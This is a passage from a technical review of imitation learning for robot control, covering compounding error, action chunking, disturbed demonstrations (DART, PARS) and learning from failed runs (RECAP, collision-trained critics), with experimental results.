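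The bound also gives a weaker guarantee when Π is large. A network with ten million 16-bit weights can represent so many policies that, if they are simply counted, the bound requires about nine billion demonstrations to guarantee the same 10 points. Finer measures of complexity give lower figures for simple policies, but the theorem is more useful for showing how error scales with the horizon than for certifying a particular robot.

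Continuous actions cause a deeper problem, because they can make the theorem's limit on extra cost useless. The proof compares the policy's runs with the expert's by the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no outcome in common. Like the slip rate, this distance counts a tiny error in a continuous action as a complete mismatch, so for two deterministic policies it stays at 2 until the error is exactly zero. The theorem then limits the extra cost to 4R times the distance, or 8R, but no run can cost more than R. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact agreement possible again but introduces the rounding errors that Cao and Xie studied.

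A policy can still succeed without the guarantee. The simulated walker's error did not grow with the horizon, even though its actions were continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the learned policy keeps the robot stable, the gap between its performance and the expert's stays within a fixed multiple of its error on the expert's states. On this account, a good enough policy must predict the expert's actions closely and also make small deviations fade. Low training error does not ensure that deviations fade.

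### How action chunks stop errors from feeding back

Deviations grow exponentially only through a loop in which a deviation alters the observation, the new observation alters the action, and the action enlarges the deviation. A robot that executes a chunk of actions without new observations breaks this loop until the chunk ends. Zhang and colleagues proved that long enough chunks prevent exponential growth when the robot is stable on its own.

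Their stability condition compares two runs with states x and x′ and actions u and u′. For some C of at least 1 and some ρ between 0 and 1, it requires

‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ ≤ Cρᵗ⁻¹‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + C Σₖ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖,

where k runs over the steps before t. This is the exponential fading of disturbances that Simchowitz and colleagues also assume for their stable systems.

The theorem also requires each chunk to be one that a stable policy would produce in some stable model of the robot, even if that model is wrong. Let K be the maximum change in the policy's action per unit change in state. Suppose two runs are a distance d apart when they begin a chunk of ℓ steps.

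1. The original gap shrinks to at most Cρ^ℓ × d by the end of the chunk.
2. The two runs start from different observations, so their planned actions differ too, by at most KCρ^(k−1) × d at the chunk's kth step.
3. By the end of the chunk, those differences add at most C²Kℓρ^(ℓ−1) × d to the gap.

The total falls below d once ℓ is large enough, so each chunk starts with a smaller gap than the last. If C and K are 1 and gaps shrink by 20% a step (ρ = 0.8), 13 steps are enough. If the policy reacts ten times as sharply (K = 10), 26 are enough. The required length grows only with the logarithm of K and C. Over a whole run, the policy's total squared deviation from the expert is then at most its error on the demonstrations times a constant that does not depend on T.

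The robot has to execute the predicted chunk of actions, because a policy that replans at every step returns to closed-loop control. In a simulated tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks at a given prediction length drastically raised the success rate. They caution that chunking is "not a silver bullet", since it depends on stability that robot arms usually get from a low-level position controller.

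If errors do not shrink on their own, executing actions in chunks only slows their growth. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a step need not shrink an existing error. In the worst case, over T steps, a policy that replans at every step multiplies its initial error by about 2ᵀ, and one that replans every k steps multiplies it by about (k + 1)^(T/k). Over 100 steps, the error grows by a factor of about 10³⁰ with single steps, 26 billion with chunks of 10 and 2,600 with chunks of 50.

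Lazzati and colleagues prove the same bound for a policy that chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation k steps old. An older observation tends to contain less accumulated error, so it is more likely to resemble those in the demonstrations. On 90 simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, single-step policies succeeded in 68.9% of runs, chunked policies in 89.2% and delayed policies in 94.0%. On the tool-hanging task, however, single-step policies succeeded in 28.0% of runs, chunked policies in 75.2% and delayed policies in 51.6%, so delay does not fully explain the advantage of chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an averaging effect, because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different earlier observations.

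### Whether chunks correct errors or make up for poor memory

An operator opening a drawer may pause for several time steps to check her grip before pulling. The camera images barely change during the pause, so a policy given only the latest one or two lacks the information to choose between waiting and pulling. An expert like this is called non-Markovian because her actions depend on past states as well as the current one.

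In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that long open-loop execution mainly helps policies with short memories imitate non-Markovian experts. They trained policies that took two frames as input and predicted 15 actions, and varied how many of those actions the robot carried out before the policy received a new observation. The four simulated tasks were assembling a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear and completing kitchen chores.

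With human demonstrations, success was highest when the robot executed an intermediate number of steps before replanning, while with scripted Markovian experts it was highest when the robot replanned after every step. The team then added hidden plans, waits of up to 16 steps and repeated alignment movements to the table-leg script, and longer execution again worked better. Short-memory policies that replanned often would hover over the leg, repeating plausible approach movements until time ran out.

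The team then tested whether compounding error could explain the same pattern. They first trained policies on 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 table-leg demonstrations. With 100, even the policy trained on the Markovian expert did best when it executed four steps at a time, which suggests that compounding error mattered. From 200 upwards, adding demonstrations changed the best number of steps only slightly.

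They also applied a variant of DAgger in which a human marks where each failed run first went wrong. The simulator then returned to that point, and the scripted expert finished the task. Starting from 200 demonstrations, they ran three rounds of 40 corrections for each combination of five execution lengths and the two scripted experts. One annotator labelled 1,500 failures. The best execution length became slightly shorter for the Markovian expert and did not noticeably change for the non-Markovian one. The corrections mainly fixed missed insertions and faulty screwing. They did not fix the hovering, perhaps because they contained the same unexplained pauses.

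Longer memory fixed much of the problem. With 200 human demonstrations, policies that saw 16 or 20 frames did best when they executed only one or two steps. With 1,000 demonstrations from the non-Markovian script, the best long-memory policies, which saw 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four steps, succeeded in 93.2% of runs, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy, which executed six steps. Each figure comes from 500 runs and from the best of five saved versions of a policy, and the 2.6-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors.

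Zeng and colleagues also tested two tasks on real robots, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag. The robots took ten steps a second, and each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Frames seen | Pill, 2 steps | Pill, 4 steps | Pill, 8 steps | Paper, 2 steps | Paper, 4 steps | Paper, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
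| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 65% |

With eight frames, the policies did best when they observed again after two steps. The best eight-frame policies beat the best two-frame policies by 18 successes to 15 on the pill task and 17 to 16 on the paper task, but there were too few trials to establish an overall gain. The improvement at two steps is clearer, from 10 successes to 18 on the pill task.

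Zeng and colleagues conclude that compounding error is a secondary influence above about 200 demonstrations in their setting. They measure how success varies with the length of open-loop execution, so their conclusion concerns why robots benefit from acting without new observations. The experiments do not show that corrections are unnecessary, because corrections could raise success at every execution length without changing which length works best.

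The threshold of 200 demonstrations may also be specific to the task. Across 90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how non-Markovian the demonstrations were and how much chunking helped, and they concluded that chunking also reduces compounding error. They used 50 demonstrations per task, well below the threshold, so the two findings are compatible.

One detail of the gear experiment supports the case for wider data. Zeng and colleagues added a little random noise to the scripted expert's actions because a policy trained only on perfect insertions would easily have strayed from the narrow set of states in those demonstrations.

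### Experts that the policy cannot represent

Foster's theorem assumes that the learner can represent the expert. A policy that sees only two frames cannot represent an operator who waits ten steps before she pulls, so short-memory policies trained on human data violate this assumption. Longer memory brings policies closer to satisfying the assumption, which is the best practical evidence that improving the policy can partly substitute for extra data. Other gaps are harder to close, such as when the operator knows that a box is heavy but the cameras do not show it.

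*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) uses the term misspecification error for the loss that remains because the learner's set of policies does not include the expert's. Neither a better algorithm nor more computation removes it. Foster and colleagues show that if the best available policy still disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps, the bound for the simplest form of behaviour cloning includes a term R × T × ε, so the bound again grows with T² when every step has a cost. More demonstrations do not shrink that term. The logarithmic loss avoids the factor T only under the stricter condition that some available policy assigns nearly the right probabilities to the expert's whole runs.

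Theory suggests that interaction can help with some of these gaps. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. For example, an operator might pick up a bag in countless ways but always set it upright in the same way. With DAgger, the operator provides corrections for the policy's own clumsy grasps, so the policy only has to learn the second skill, which takes a few episodes. A policy trained on demonstrations alone has to imitate the first action, which can take arbitrarily many demonstrations. In another of their examples, a state that the expert never visits would reveal which of two experts provided the demonstrations. DAgger doesn't help there, because the learner has to visit that state deliberately to use it.

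Viano and colleagues found that, with interaction, a learner needs only the expert's value function. They also found that, with demonstrations alone, an important class of methods that estimate values from recorded runs can fall short of the expert even with unlimited data. These methods try to match the expert's return without matching the states she visits, so they can reach states where the recordings offer no guidance.

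Interaction does not fix every mismatch. In the table-leg experiment, corrections did not stop the hovering. A policy could also stop when it has no reliable action to copy. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitators that may abstain when the robot's dynamics change, and extends the method to experts the learner cannot represent. The method allows a few unnecessary stops in familiar conditions to reduce late stops in changed ones. Stopping makes sense when a person is beside the arm, but it will not keep a load that is already slipping from falling.

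### Completing the task and avoiding harm

Foster's theorem applies to any bounded cost, including one that counts only collisions. With that cost, it limits how much more often the policy collides than the operator does. This is the strongest safety guarantee this view can support, and it holds only when the theorem's assumptions do. Tightly limiting rare events also takes many demonstrations. With a million candidate policies, holding the extra collision rate to one in 10,000 would take about 1.4 million. Like the earlier bounds, the guarantee covers only the conditions in which the operators worked. Even if a person appeared in one demonstration run in a thousand, a policy could mishandle every such encounter and add only 0.001 to its average cost.

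The experiments measure whether the robot finishes the task, not whether it acts safely. In the kitchen task, one short-memory policy headed for the light switch, swerved towards a knob and collided. That run counted as a failure, the same as a run in which the robot hovered harmlessly until time ran out. A run in which the arm bumped something but still finished the task would count as a success. The tests also include no people reaching into the workspace, so a success rate of 93.2% doesn't show how the policy would respond to a person doing so.

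Long chunks make that encounter more dangerous. Zeng and colleagues note that leading systems can act for half a second to a second without new observations. Delayed policies are no better. A policy that always acts on an observation ten steps old cannot respond to a hand until ten steps after it appears, whereas a chunked policy sometimes replans just after the hand arrives. Both methods resist compounding error by ignoring recent observations, which a robot needs when someone reaches in front of it.

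Long memory with frequent replanning removes most of this delay. At ten steps a second, a policy that takes a new image after one or two steps would receive one showing the hand within 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. However, Zeng and colleagues point out that each added frame enlarges the range of possible inputs and makes unfamiliar ones more likely. If no demonstration contains a hand, the policy would receive the image promptly but have no recorded response to copy.

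## The view that demonstrations should be disturbed on purpose

Supporters of this view want the policy to learn recoveries from the demonstrator. If something pushes the arm off course while an operator is demonstrating, she has to bring it back, and the recording shows how. The learned policy does not have to run during data collection, so there is no need to let a half-trained policy carry, for example, a heavy box past a shelf. A less demanding variant leaves the operator undisturbed and edits her recordings afterwards, so that the robot appears to be off course and a program computes the return.

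### Shifted roads and side cameras

Driving researchers simulated such disturbances early on, instead of making the driver swerve. Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon trained ALVINN, a small neural network, to steer a converted van using about five minutes of a person's driving. Pomerleau observed in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a driver who keeps to the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back there. His software therefore made 14 extra images from each camera frame, in which the van seemed to be up to 1.25 metres to one side or turned by up to 6 degrees. It labelled each image with a steering direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been aiming for.

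Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a similar system at the chip maker NVIDIA. While a person drove, three cameras recorded the view through the windscreen. The left and right cameras captured roughly what the centre camera would see if the car were out of position. Software simulated further shifts and rotations, with twice the spread the team had measured in human driving. The team labelled each of these off-position images with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. They collected about 72 hours of driving, and on a typical local trip the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns.

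NVIDIA's software simulated a shift by treating everything below the horizon as flat ground. This distorts anything that stands above the road, such as cars, poles and trees. Bojarski and colleagues found that the distortions did little harm to training, but their network only had to follow the road. For a policy that has to avoid collisions, the edited images would be least accurate in showing the objects it most needs to see correctly.

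Editing also requires a formula for the right action. In lane keeping the formula is simple geometry, but nobody has an equally simple one for a box slipping out of a gripper. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) covers another option, adding noise to the steering during the drive so that the car actually drifts and the driver has to correct it.

### DART and the size of the disturbance

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, applied this idea to robots in general. DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) adds random noise to the expert's actions and chooses the noise to resemble the mistakes the policy is likely to make. It works in rounds:

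1. The expert gives some demonstrations, with an initial level of noise.
2. A policy π̂ trains on them.
3. The algorithm compares the policy's actions with the expert's and computes the covariance of the differences, Σ̂ = (1/T) E[Σₜ (π̂(sₜ) − π*(sₜ))(π̂(sₜ) − π*(sₜ))ᵀ].
4. It scales Σ̂ up or down to match a guess at the final policy's total error.
5. The expert gives more demonstrations with Gaussian noise of that covariance, and the policy retrains on everything.

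If the policy errs mostly sideways, the expert will have to deal mostly with sideways nudges.

Laskey and colleagues justify this with a bound. The gap between the policy's error on its own states and its error on the training data is at most T√(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly the demonstrated runs cover the policy's runs. With a deterministic expert and an imperfect policy, KL is infinite, as is the density ratio, because the policy reaches states the expert never reached. Gaussian noise gives every action some probability, which makes KL finite. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a state can have a positive probability and still never appear in a real dataset. Laskey and colleagues also accept that noise brings no improvement if the robot can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data, which agrees with the view that a good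 enough policy suffices.

In tests on four simulated walking and running robots, DART performed as well as DAgger. On the most complex, a humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert. Those early policies would presumably have broken a real humanoid.

Four people then trained a Toyota robot to clear a path through groceries in a cupboard to reach a mustard bottle. Each policy learned from 40 demonstrations, the first 10 without noise. Policies trained without noise succeeded 49% of the time, and those trained with DART succeeded 79% of the time. When the team doubled the variance of the noise, making a typical nudge about 1.4 times as large, success fell to 72%, perhaps because the operators found it harder to compensate.

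### Which action to execute and which to record

DART still retrains the policy between rounds to set the noise. Zhang and colleagues, whose results on action chunks appear above, proved that a single round with fixed noise is enough under certain conditions. Their procedure is:

1. Choose a noise scale σ.
2. Record half of the demonstrations in the ordinary way.
3. In the other half, let the expert choose her action a = π*(s) at each step, but have the robot execute a + σz, where z is a fresh random vector of length at most 1.
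4. Record the pair (s, a), leaving out the noise.
5. Train once on all the data by behaviour cloning.

The noise changes where the robot goes, but the label is still the action the expert intended there. If the dataset recorded the noisy action instead, the policy would learn to imitate the noise. In a test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, large noise ruined the policy when the labels were noisy and improved it when they were clean.

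Let D be the policy's total squared prediction error on the mixed data, and E its total squared deviation from the expert over a run, counting at most 1 per step. The theorem states that

E ≤ C × T × D/σ²,

where C depends on how stable the system is under the expert's control and how smoothly the robot and the policies respond. The system need not be stable on its own, which is the case where action chunks do not help. For a given prediction error, doubling the noise cuts the bound to a quarter. There is a ceiling on σ, however, and it gets lower as the responses of the robot or the expert become more abrupt.

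The undisturbed half matters because disturbed runs can miss the ordinary path. Suppose an operator always returns the hand exactly to the centre line, but a new nudge arrives at every step, so the hand is almost never on the line when she acts. When there are many directions of movement, nearly all the states lie about σ from the line, and a policy could match every disturbed recording yet still do the wrong thing on the line itself. One clean run would be enough to show the mistake. If all the data are noisy, the bound gains a term that grows with σ, and only tiny disturbances are worthwhile.

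### Why the expert need not be asked again

Zhang and colleagues argue that running the learned policy, as DAgger does, is unnecessary because the policy's mistakes and the noise both affect the robot through its commanded actions. A robot that magnifies small sideways errors also magnifies small sideways nudges, so the disturbed runs vary most in the directions where mistakes would grow fastest. The policy's errors grow slowly in directions where the noise hardly moves the robot. The policy therefore only needs to match the expert's actions near the path and the way those actions change as the robot is displaced in the sensitive directions.

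This reasoning shows only how a policy that is already close to the expert can stay close, and it assumes smooth dynamics. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much repeated interaction might add in practice, and they warn that equal noise in all directions may not suit highly dexterous robots.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods over 300-step runs, training five policies for each setting. DAgger and DART divided the same number of demonstrations into five rounds. On HalfCheetah, large enough fixed noise did about as well as both. On a simulated humanoid, it did better than either, which they attribute to DAgger's poor early policies and DART's overly aggressive shaping of the noise.

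Laskey and colleagues had found the opposite about unshaped noise, which performed badly in their tests and produced unsafe policies. The size of the noise probably explains much of the disagreement. Laskey and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 in each of the humanoid's 17 actions, whereas the largest humanoid noise that Zhang and colleagues tried works out to about 0.06 per action. Zhang and colleagues also added no noise to half of their demonstrations.

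### Disturbing the record instead of the robot

Two methods from September 2026 return to editing recorded data, as Pomerleau did, but for robot arms. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, propose PARS (Perturbation-Augmented Recovery Supervision), which needs no new demonstrations and no expert. Their policies predict 20 steps of motion at a time. During training, PARS shifts the recorded joint angles and gripper reading by a small random amount and leaves the rest of the observation alone. From this false starting point, the policy has to reproduce only steps 11 to 20 of the demonstrated motion. Steps 1 to 10 have no target, so the policy can use them to get back:

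loss = ℓ(f(o), a) + λ × ℓ(f(õ)₁₁₋₂₀, a₁₁₋₂₀),

where o is the recorded observation, õ the shifted one, f(o) the predicted motion, a the demonstrated motion, ℓ the usual training loss and λ a weight. Ordinary noise augmentation also shifts the input but keeps all 20 steps as the target, which mainly teaches the policy to ignore the shift.

Park and Lee tested six kinds of policy on 51 simulated tasks from RLBench, a manipulation benchmark, with 100 demonstrations per task, and reported average success rates.

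| Policy | Demonstrations only | Ordinary noise augmentation | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 58.0% | 60.0% | 66.9% |
| Streaming flow | 49.8% | 46.7% | 61.6% |
| Transformer | 57.4% | 59.3% | 67.7% |
| Action Chunking with Transformers | 58.8% | 60.0% | 68.2% |
| Diffusion | 47.6% | 46.2% | 56.0% |
| Diffusion with filtered candidates | 53.5% | 56.7% | 60.2% |

The PARS column uses the best setting for each task, which probably inflates the results a little, but gains of 7 to 12 points across such different policies are hard to attribute to selection alone. Park and Lee also started the policies from off-course states that the original versions had reached. With PARS, four of the six policies planned motions that ended closer to the demonstrations than they began. The other two, both diffusion policies, still moved away, though less than before. None of these policies used camera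 images, and Park and Lee have not yet tried PARS on a physical robot.

In PARS, the researcher picks the size of the shift for each task. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) estimates that size from the policy's errors. It builds on HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the expert watches the policy run and takes over when she sees trouble. After each round, the method shifts the states in her recorded interventions and uses a simple controller to generate a smooth return to her path.

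As in DART, the method estimates the shape of the noise, Σ̂, by comparing the policy's predictions with the expert's recorded motion. To estimate the size, it relies on how diffusion policies produce a motion, which is by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. Adding some noise to the expert's motion and letting the policy remove it gives a motion somewhere between the expert's and the policy's own. The method runs 13 such blends in simulation, measures how far each settles from the expert's path, and extrapolates to a distance W for the policy on its own. The final covariance is Σ̂ × ‖W‖²/tr(Σ̂), which has the shape of Σ̂ and an overall size set by W.

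Wang and Kantor tested it on a simulated three-link arm that had to reach through clutter, with a motion planner in place of a human expert. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 68.0% of runs. Over five rounds, HG-DAgger rose from 79.9% to 87.3% and the calibrated version from 82.0% to 89.3%. The calibrated version averaged 2.8 points higher with the same interventions, and did about as well as the best fixed noise level chosen in hindsight.

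They also simulated an arm reaching for a lever in a cramped engine bay, this time with camera images. After one round, the calibrated version succeeded in 68.8% of runs and HG-DAgger in 57.4%, but with only three repeats the gap could be due to chance. The method shifted the joint angles but reused the original images, so the images in the shifted examples did not quite match the joint angles.

Policy-Calibrated DAgger is a hybrid. It learns more from each correction, but the policy still has to run and get close to a collision or stall before the expert steps in.

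### What one centimetre of noise teaches

Suppose the operator carries the heavy box past the shelf at a distance of 10 cm, and at every step a random nudge displaces it. The nudges are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 6 mm, and she removes a fifth of any deviation at each step. The box's position then varies around her intended path with a standard deviation of 6/√(1 − 0.8²) = 10 mm.

The recordings now contain thousands of returns from 9 cm and many from 8 cm. These disturbed demonstrations are a direct remedy for drift, and they may be all that a policy with errors of a few millimetres needs, because it will correct a 3 mm slip before the slip can grow.

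A clearance of 2 cm is eight standard deviations from the mean. At 15 steps a second, the operator would have to record for more than a million years before one was likely. A policy that has learned to steer away from the shelf at 8 cm might do the same at 2 cm, but no recording shows whether it should, and stopping might be safer when a heavy load is in motion.

The nudges also don't show what to do when the box slips, because they move the hand and the box together, while a slip moves the box relative to the hand. Noise in the gripper's command could cause slips, but the theorem assumes smooth responses, and a grip tends to hold until it suddenly fails. PARS might even train the policy to ignore slips. If it shifts the arm by a centimetre but leaves the box's recorded position unchanged, the box appears to have moved in the gripper, yet the training target is still to rejoin the planned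 motion.

A person reaching for the shelf is even harder to capture in the demonstrations, because adding noise to the robot's commands does not make a passer-by appear.

### What larger disturbances cost

Disturbances can be made stronger only as far as the expert can cope with them. On the simulated humanoid, Zhang and colleagues set the upper limit on noise at the level where the expert's falls had cut the recorded data to about 80% of its full length. In simulation, a fall loses a few seconds of data. Human experts have the added problem of reacting late, so the dataset pairs their corrections with states the robot has already left, which makes the labels misleading.

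Larger disturbances can also make the policy worse. In Wang and Kantor's arm experiment, the best fixed noise in the first round was 8 to 16 times the arm's typical movement per step, but by the fourth round it was 2 to 4 times. With noise at 16 times the typical movement, the success rate after five rounds was 84.8%, lower than with no noise. A large shift in a narrow passage may put the arm where a smooth return would hit something. As the policy improves, it also benefits less from examples of returning from so far away.

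Disturbed demonstrations also look like poor-quality data. RoboMIND's inspectors reject demonstrations with jerky movements or shaking arms, so a team with similar rules that disturbed its operators on purpose would have to change those rules or lose the data.

The physical risk grows quickly with the size of the disturbances. To bring the box within 2 cm of the shelf on one step in a thousand, they would have to raise the standard deviation of the box's position from 10 mm to about 26 mm. If the operator corrected no harder near the shelf, the box would then reach the shelf on about one step in 18,000, or once every 20 minutes of recording at 15 steps a second.

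## The view that a policy must also learn from failures

Operators who always clear the shelf by 10 cm show that 10 cm is enough, but not how much less would also be enough. A heavy box sways as it moves, so it might strike the shelf whenever the planned gap is under 9 cm, or only when it is under 1 cm. Or the operators may have had no limit in mind and kept 10 cm out of habit. The recordings would look the same in all three cases, so a learner cannot tell how small a gap is dangerous. Supporters of the fourth view conclude that a robot also needs examples in which something went wrong.

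### What a failure adds

Let c be the smallest planned gap at which the box passes safely. If the operators' choice of path does not depend on c, the recordings are equally probable for every c up to the smallest gap they contain. A thousand more runs at 10 cm would not change that. Disturbed demonstrations can only lower the upper bound on c. If a nudge takes the box to 7 cm and it still passes safely, c is at most 7 cm but could be any smaller value. A run in which the box hits the shelf from a planned gap of 2 cm shows that c is greater than 2 cm, so c must lie between 2 and 7 cm.

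Good operators keep more distance from hazards than they need, so their demonstrations don't show exactly where the safety limit is. A robot that assumed they took the shortest safe path would infer from a 10 cm detour that the limit was close to 10 cm, and would probably be too cautious.

A policy that can always keep 10 cm of clearance does not need the limit c, but c matters when the usual path is blocked. If someone leaves a trolley in the aisle and only 4 cm of clearance remains, the robot should wait if c is 9 cm and can go ahead if c is 1 cm.

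Ahmed and Begum (2026) similarly argue in *TAIL-Safe* that finding the boundary between the states from which a policy succeeds and those from which it fails requires observing the policy fail.

### Why a failed run cannot simply be copied

*π*0.6* (2025), a paper by the robotics company Physical Intelligence about one of its VLAs, points out that a policy trained to copy its own past runs would learn to repeat its mistakes.

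Training the policy to avoid everything in a failed run would not work either, because most of the actions may have been right. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, into an espresso machine. The robot has trouble with the insertion because it grasped the portafilter at the wrong angle earlier. Finding the action that caused a later result is called credit assignment. Even identifying the bad grasp rules out only one angle and does not show which of the others to use.

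Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn from failed runs without copying them. Some label each action as good or bad and train the policy on both. Others use failures to train a separate network that evaluates actions, then use it either to guide the policy's training or to override the policy while the robot is running.

### From rare mistakes to labelled ones

Physical Intelligence's first general-purpose vision-language-action model learned from unlabelled mistakes. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) wrote in *π0* that high-quality data rarely contain mistakes and so do not teach a model to recover from them. They trained the model first on more than 10,000 hours of varied recordings, some of low quality, and then on 5 to 100 or more hours of carefully chosen demonstrations for each task. They hoped the model would imitate the good data where it could and use recoveries learned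 in the first stage when something went wrong.

A year later, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, introduced RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), where RL stands for reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. After an initial round of training on demonstrations, it works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each run as a success or a failure, and in some runs an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
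2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images and the instruction how many steps remain before the task is complete. For runs that end in failure, it learns to predict a large penalty.
3. The value function gives each recorded action an advantage, which measures whether the robot's prospects improved or worsened after it.
4. The policy retrains on all the data, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input. Expert corrections always count as positive.
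5. When the robot works on its own, its input always includes the positive label.

The reward is −1 for every step before the last. The last step earns 0 if the run succeeded and a large negative number if it failed. With rₖ for the reward at step k and V for the value function's prediction, the advantage of the action at step t is

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ),

where n is the number of steps over which the method looks ahead. Suppose V predicts that 1,000 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot has saved 50 steps. If it fumbled the portafilter and V now predicts 1,300 remaining steps, the advantage is −50 − 1,300 + 1,000 = −350. The action gets the positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task.

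Bayes' rule explains why the label improves the policy:

π(a | o, positive) = π(a | o) × P(positive | o, a) / P(positive | o).

Suppose half of the recorded grasps are at a good angle, and 80% of those receive the positive label, compared with 20% of the bad ones. A policy that copied all the grasps would choose the good angle half the time, but a policy trained with the labels and given the positive label would choose it 80% of the time. If a good action never appears in the data, π(a | o) in the formula is zero and no label can raise it. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP explores little and finds new solutions only through human interventions and randomness in the policy.

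### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on making a double espresso, folding laundry, and assembling and labelling cardboard boxes in a factory. They compared the final policies with policies that had the same kind of pretraining but learned the task only from demonstrations. On the espresso task and the harder laundry task, the final policies achieved more than twice as many successes per hour and failed about half as often. Their success rates exceeded 90% on everything except the harder laundry task.

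Most of these gains came from successes, failures and expert corrections together, so it is unclear how much the failures contributed. Two of the laundry experiments at least exclude the corrections. In one, the robots folded T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 autonomous runs, and throughput rose by 50%. In the other, the researchers laid out a shirt in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 runs, with no new demonstrations, the policy folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. This is good evidence that a robot can unlearn a specific mistake from labelled experience, at least when its own runs also include the right action.

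Amin and colleagues also question DAgger's assumption that the expert always supplies the right action. They found that taking over a running robot disrupts it, that even experts correct it inconsistently, and that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and let the robot improve the rest through practice.

### Failed runs with a description attached

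Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, extended the idea from single tasks to the training of a general model. Their data include failed demonstrations, successful ones with many mistakes, and runs that earlier models made during tests, including those from RECAP's training. Each episode comes with metadata, which is a short description of how it went:

- its length, to the nearest 500 steps
- a quality score from 1 to 5
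- a label for each segment that records whether the robot made a mistake, such as missing a grasp or doing the wrong part of the task

Human annotators score the episodes for quality and label the mistakes. When the robot works on its own, its prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a length at the 15th percentile of the recorded episodes. The model thus learns what bad runs look like but is prompted to produce good ones. These human judgements replace the advantages that RECAP estimates, and are coarser but need no value function.

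The resulting single model roughly matched the separate RECAP policies on their own tasks, and completed more boxes and difficult laundry per hour. Ai and colleagues then trained one version without metadata and another without the test runs. Both did worse on every task, especially in throughput. Removing the test runs also removed many fast, successful runs by the RECAP policies, so the second comparison does not isolate the value of failures.

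In a more relevant experiment, the team ranked human laundry demonstrations by speed and fold quality, then trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them, each with and without metadata. Models trained with metadata kept improving as worse demonstrations were added, while those trained without it could get worse. This suggests that poor episodes contain useful information if someone can label them, and that the filters described earlier discard it. But the poor episodes here were slow or untidy folds, so the experiment does not show that a model learns about danger in the same way.

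π0.7 was still the newest model in Physical Intelligence's list of research posts in late October 2026. Earlier that month, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets customers fine-tune the company's latest models on their own data.

### A critic that learns from collisions

Wang and colleagues separate the two kinds of data more strictly. They hold that a collision shows where not to be but gives no valid action to copy, so they use collisions to train only the critic, the part of the system that estimates how good each action is, and never the policy.

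Their robot has to reach a goal in a cluttered room without a map, using a laser scanner. The 200,000 training samples came from an existing navigation policy in simulation, with nine samples from successful runs for every one from a run that ended in a collision. The critic learns from both, with a reward for reaching the goal, a penalty for a collision and a small reward for getting closer. The policy then learns from the successful runs by minimising

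−Σ exp(βA(s, a)) × log π(a | s),

where A is the critic's estimate of the action's advantage and β, set to 1, controls how much it counts. An action with an advantage of 1 therefore gets about seven times the weight of an action with an advantage of −1. If a successful run squeezed past a corner where other runs crashed, the critic should rate that part poorly, and the policy will copy it less.

The team compared this method with three others in three simulated rooms.

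| Training method | Success | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on successes | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on successes | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on successes and collisions, mixed | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Collisions for the critic only | 85.3% | 10.9% |

The methods ranked in the order the theory predicts, with plain mixing worst, but the differences are small. The reported percentages correspond to 49 collisions in 450 runs for the new method and 59 for behaviour cloning, a gap of about one standard error. The mixed version also differs from the new method in a second way, because it leaves collisions at their full 10% share of the data, while the new method cuts them to 1.5% of the critic's training data. Wang and colleagues chose this small share so that the critic would learn from collisions without letting them dominate its training and make the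 robot too cautious.

They also ran the policies on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. Their own policy reached its goals, while the others collided or got stuck. In one run, it avoided a pedestrian who appeared suddenly. These are individual demonstrations, so they give little idea of how often the robot would avoid a person.

### Failed runs as routes back

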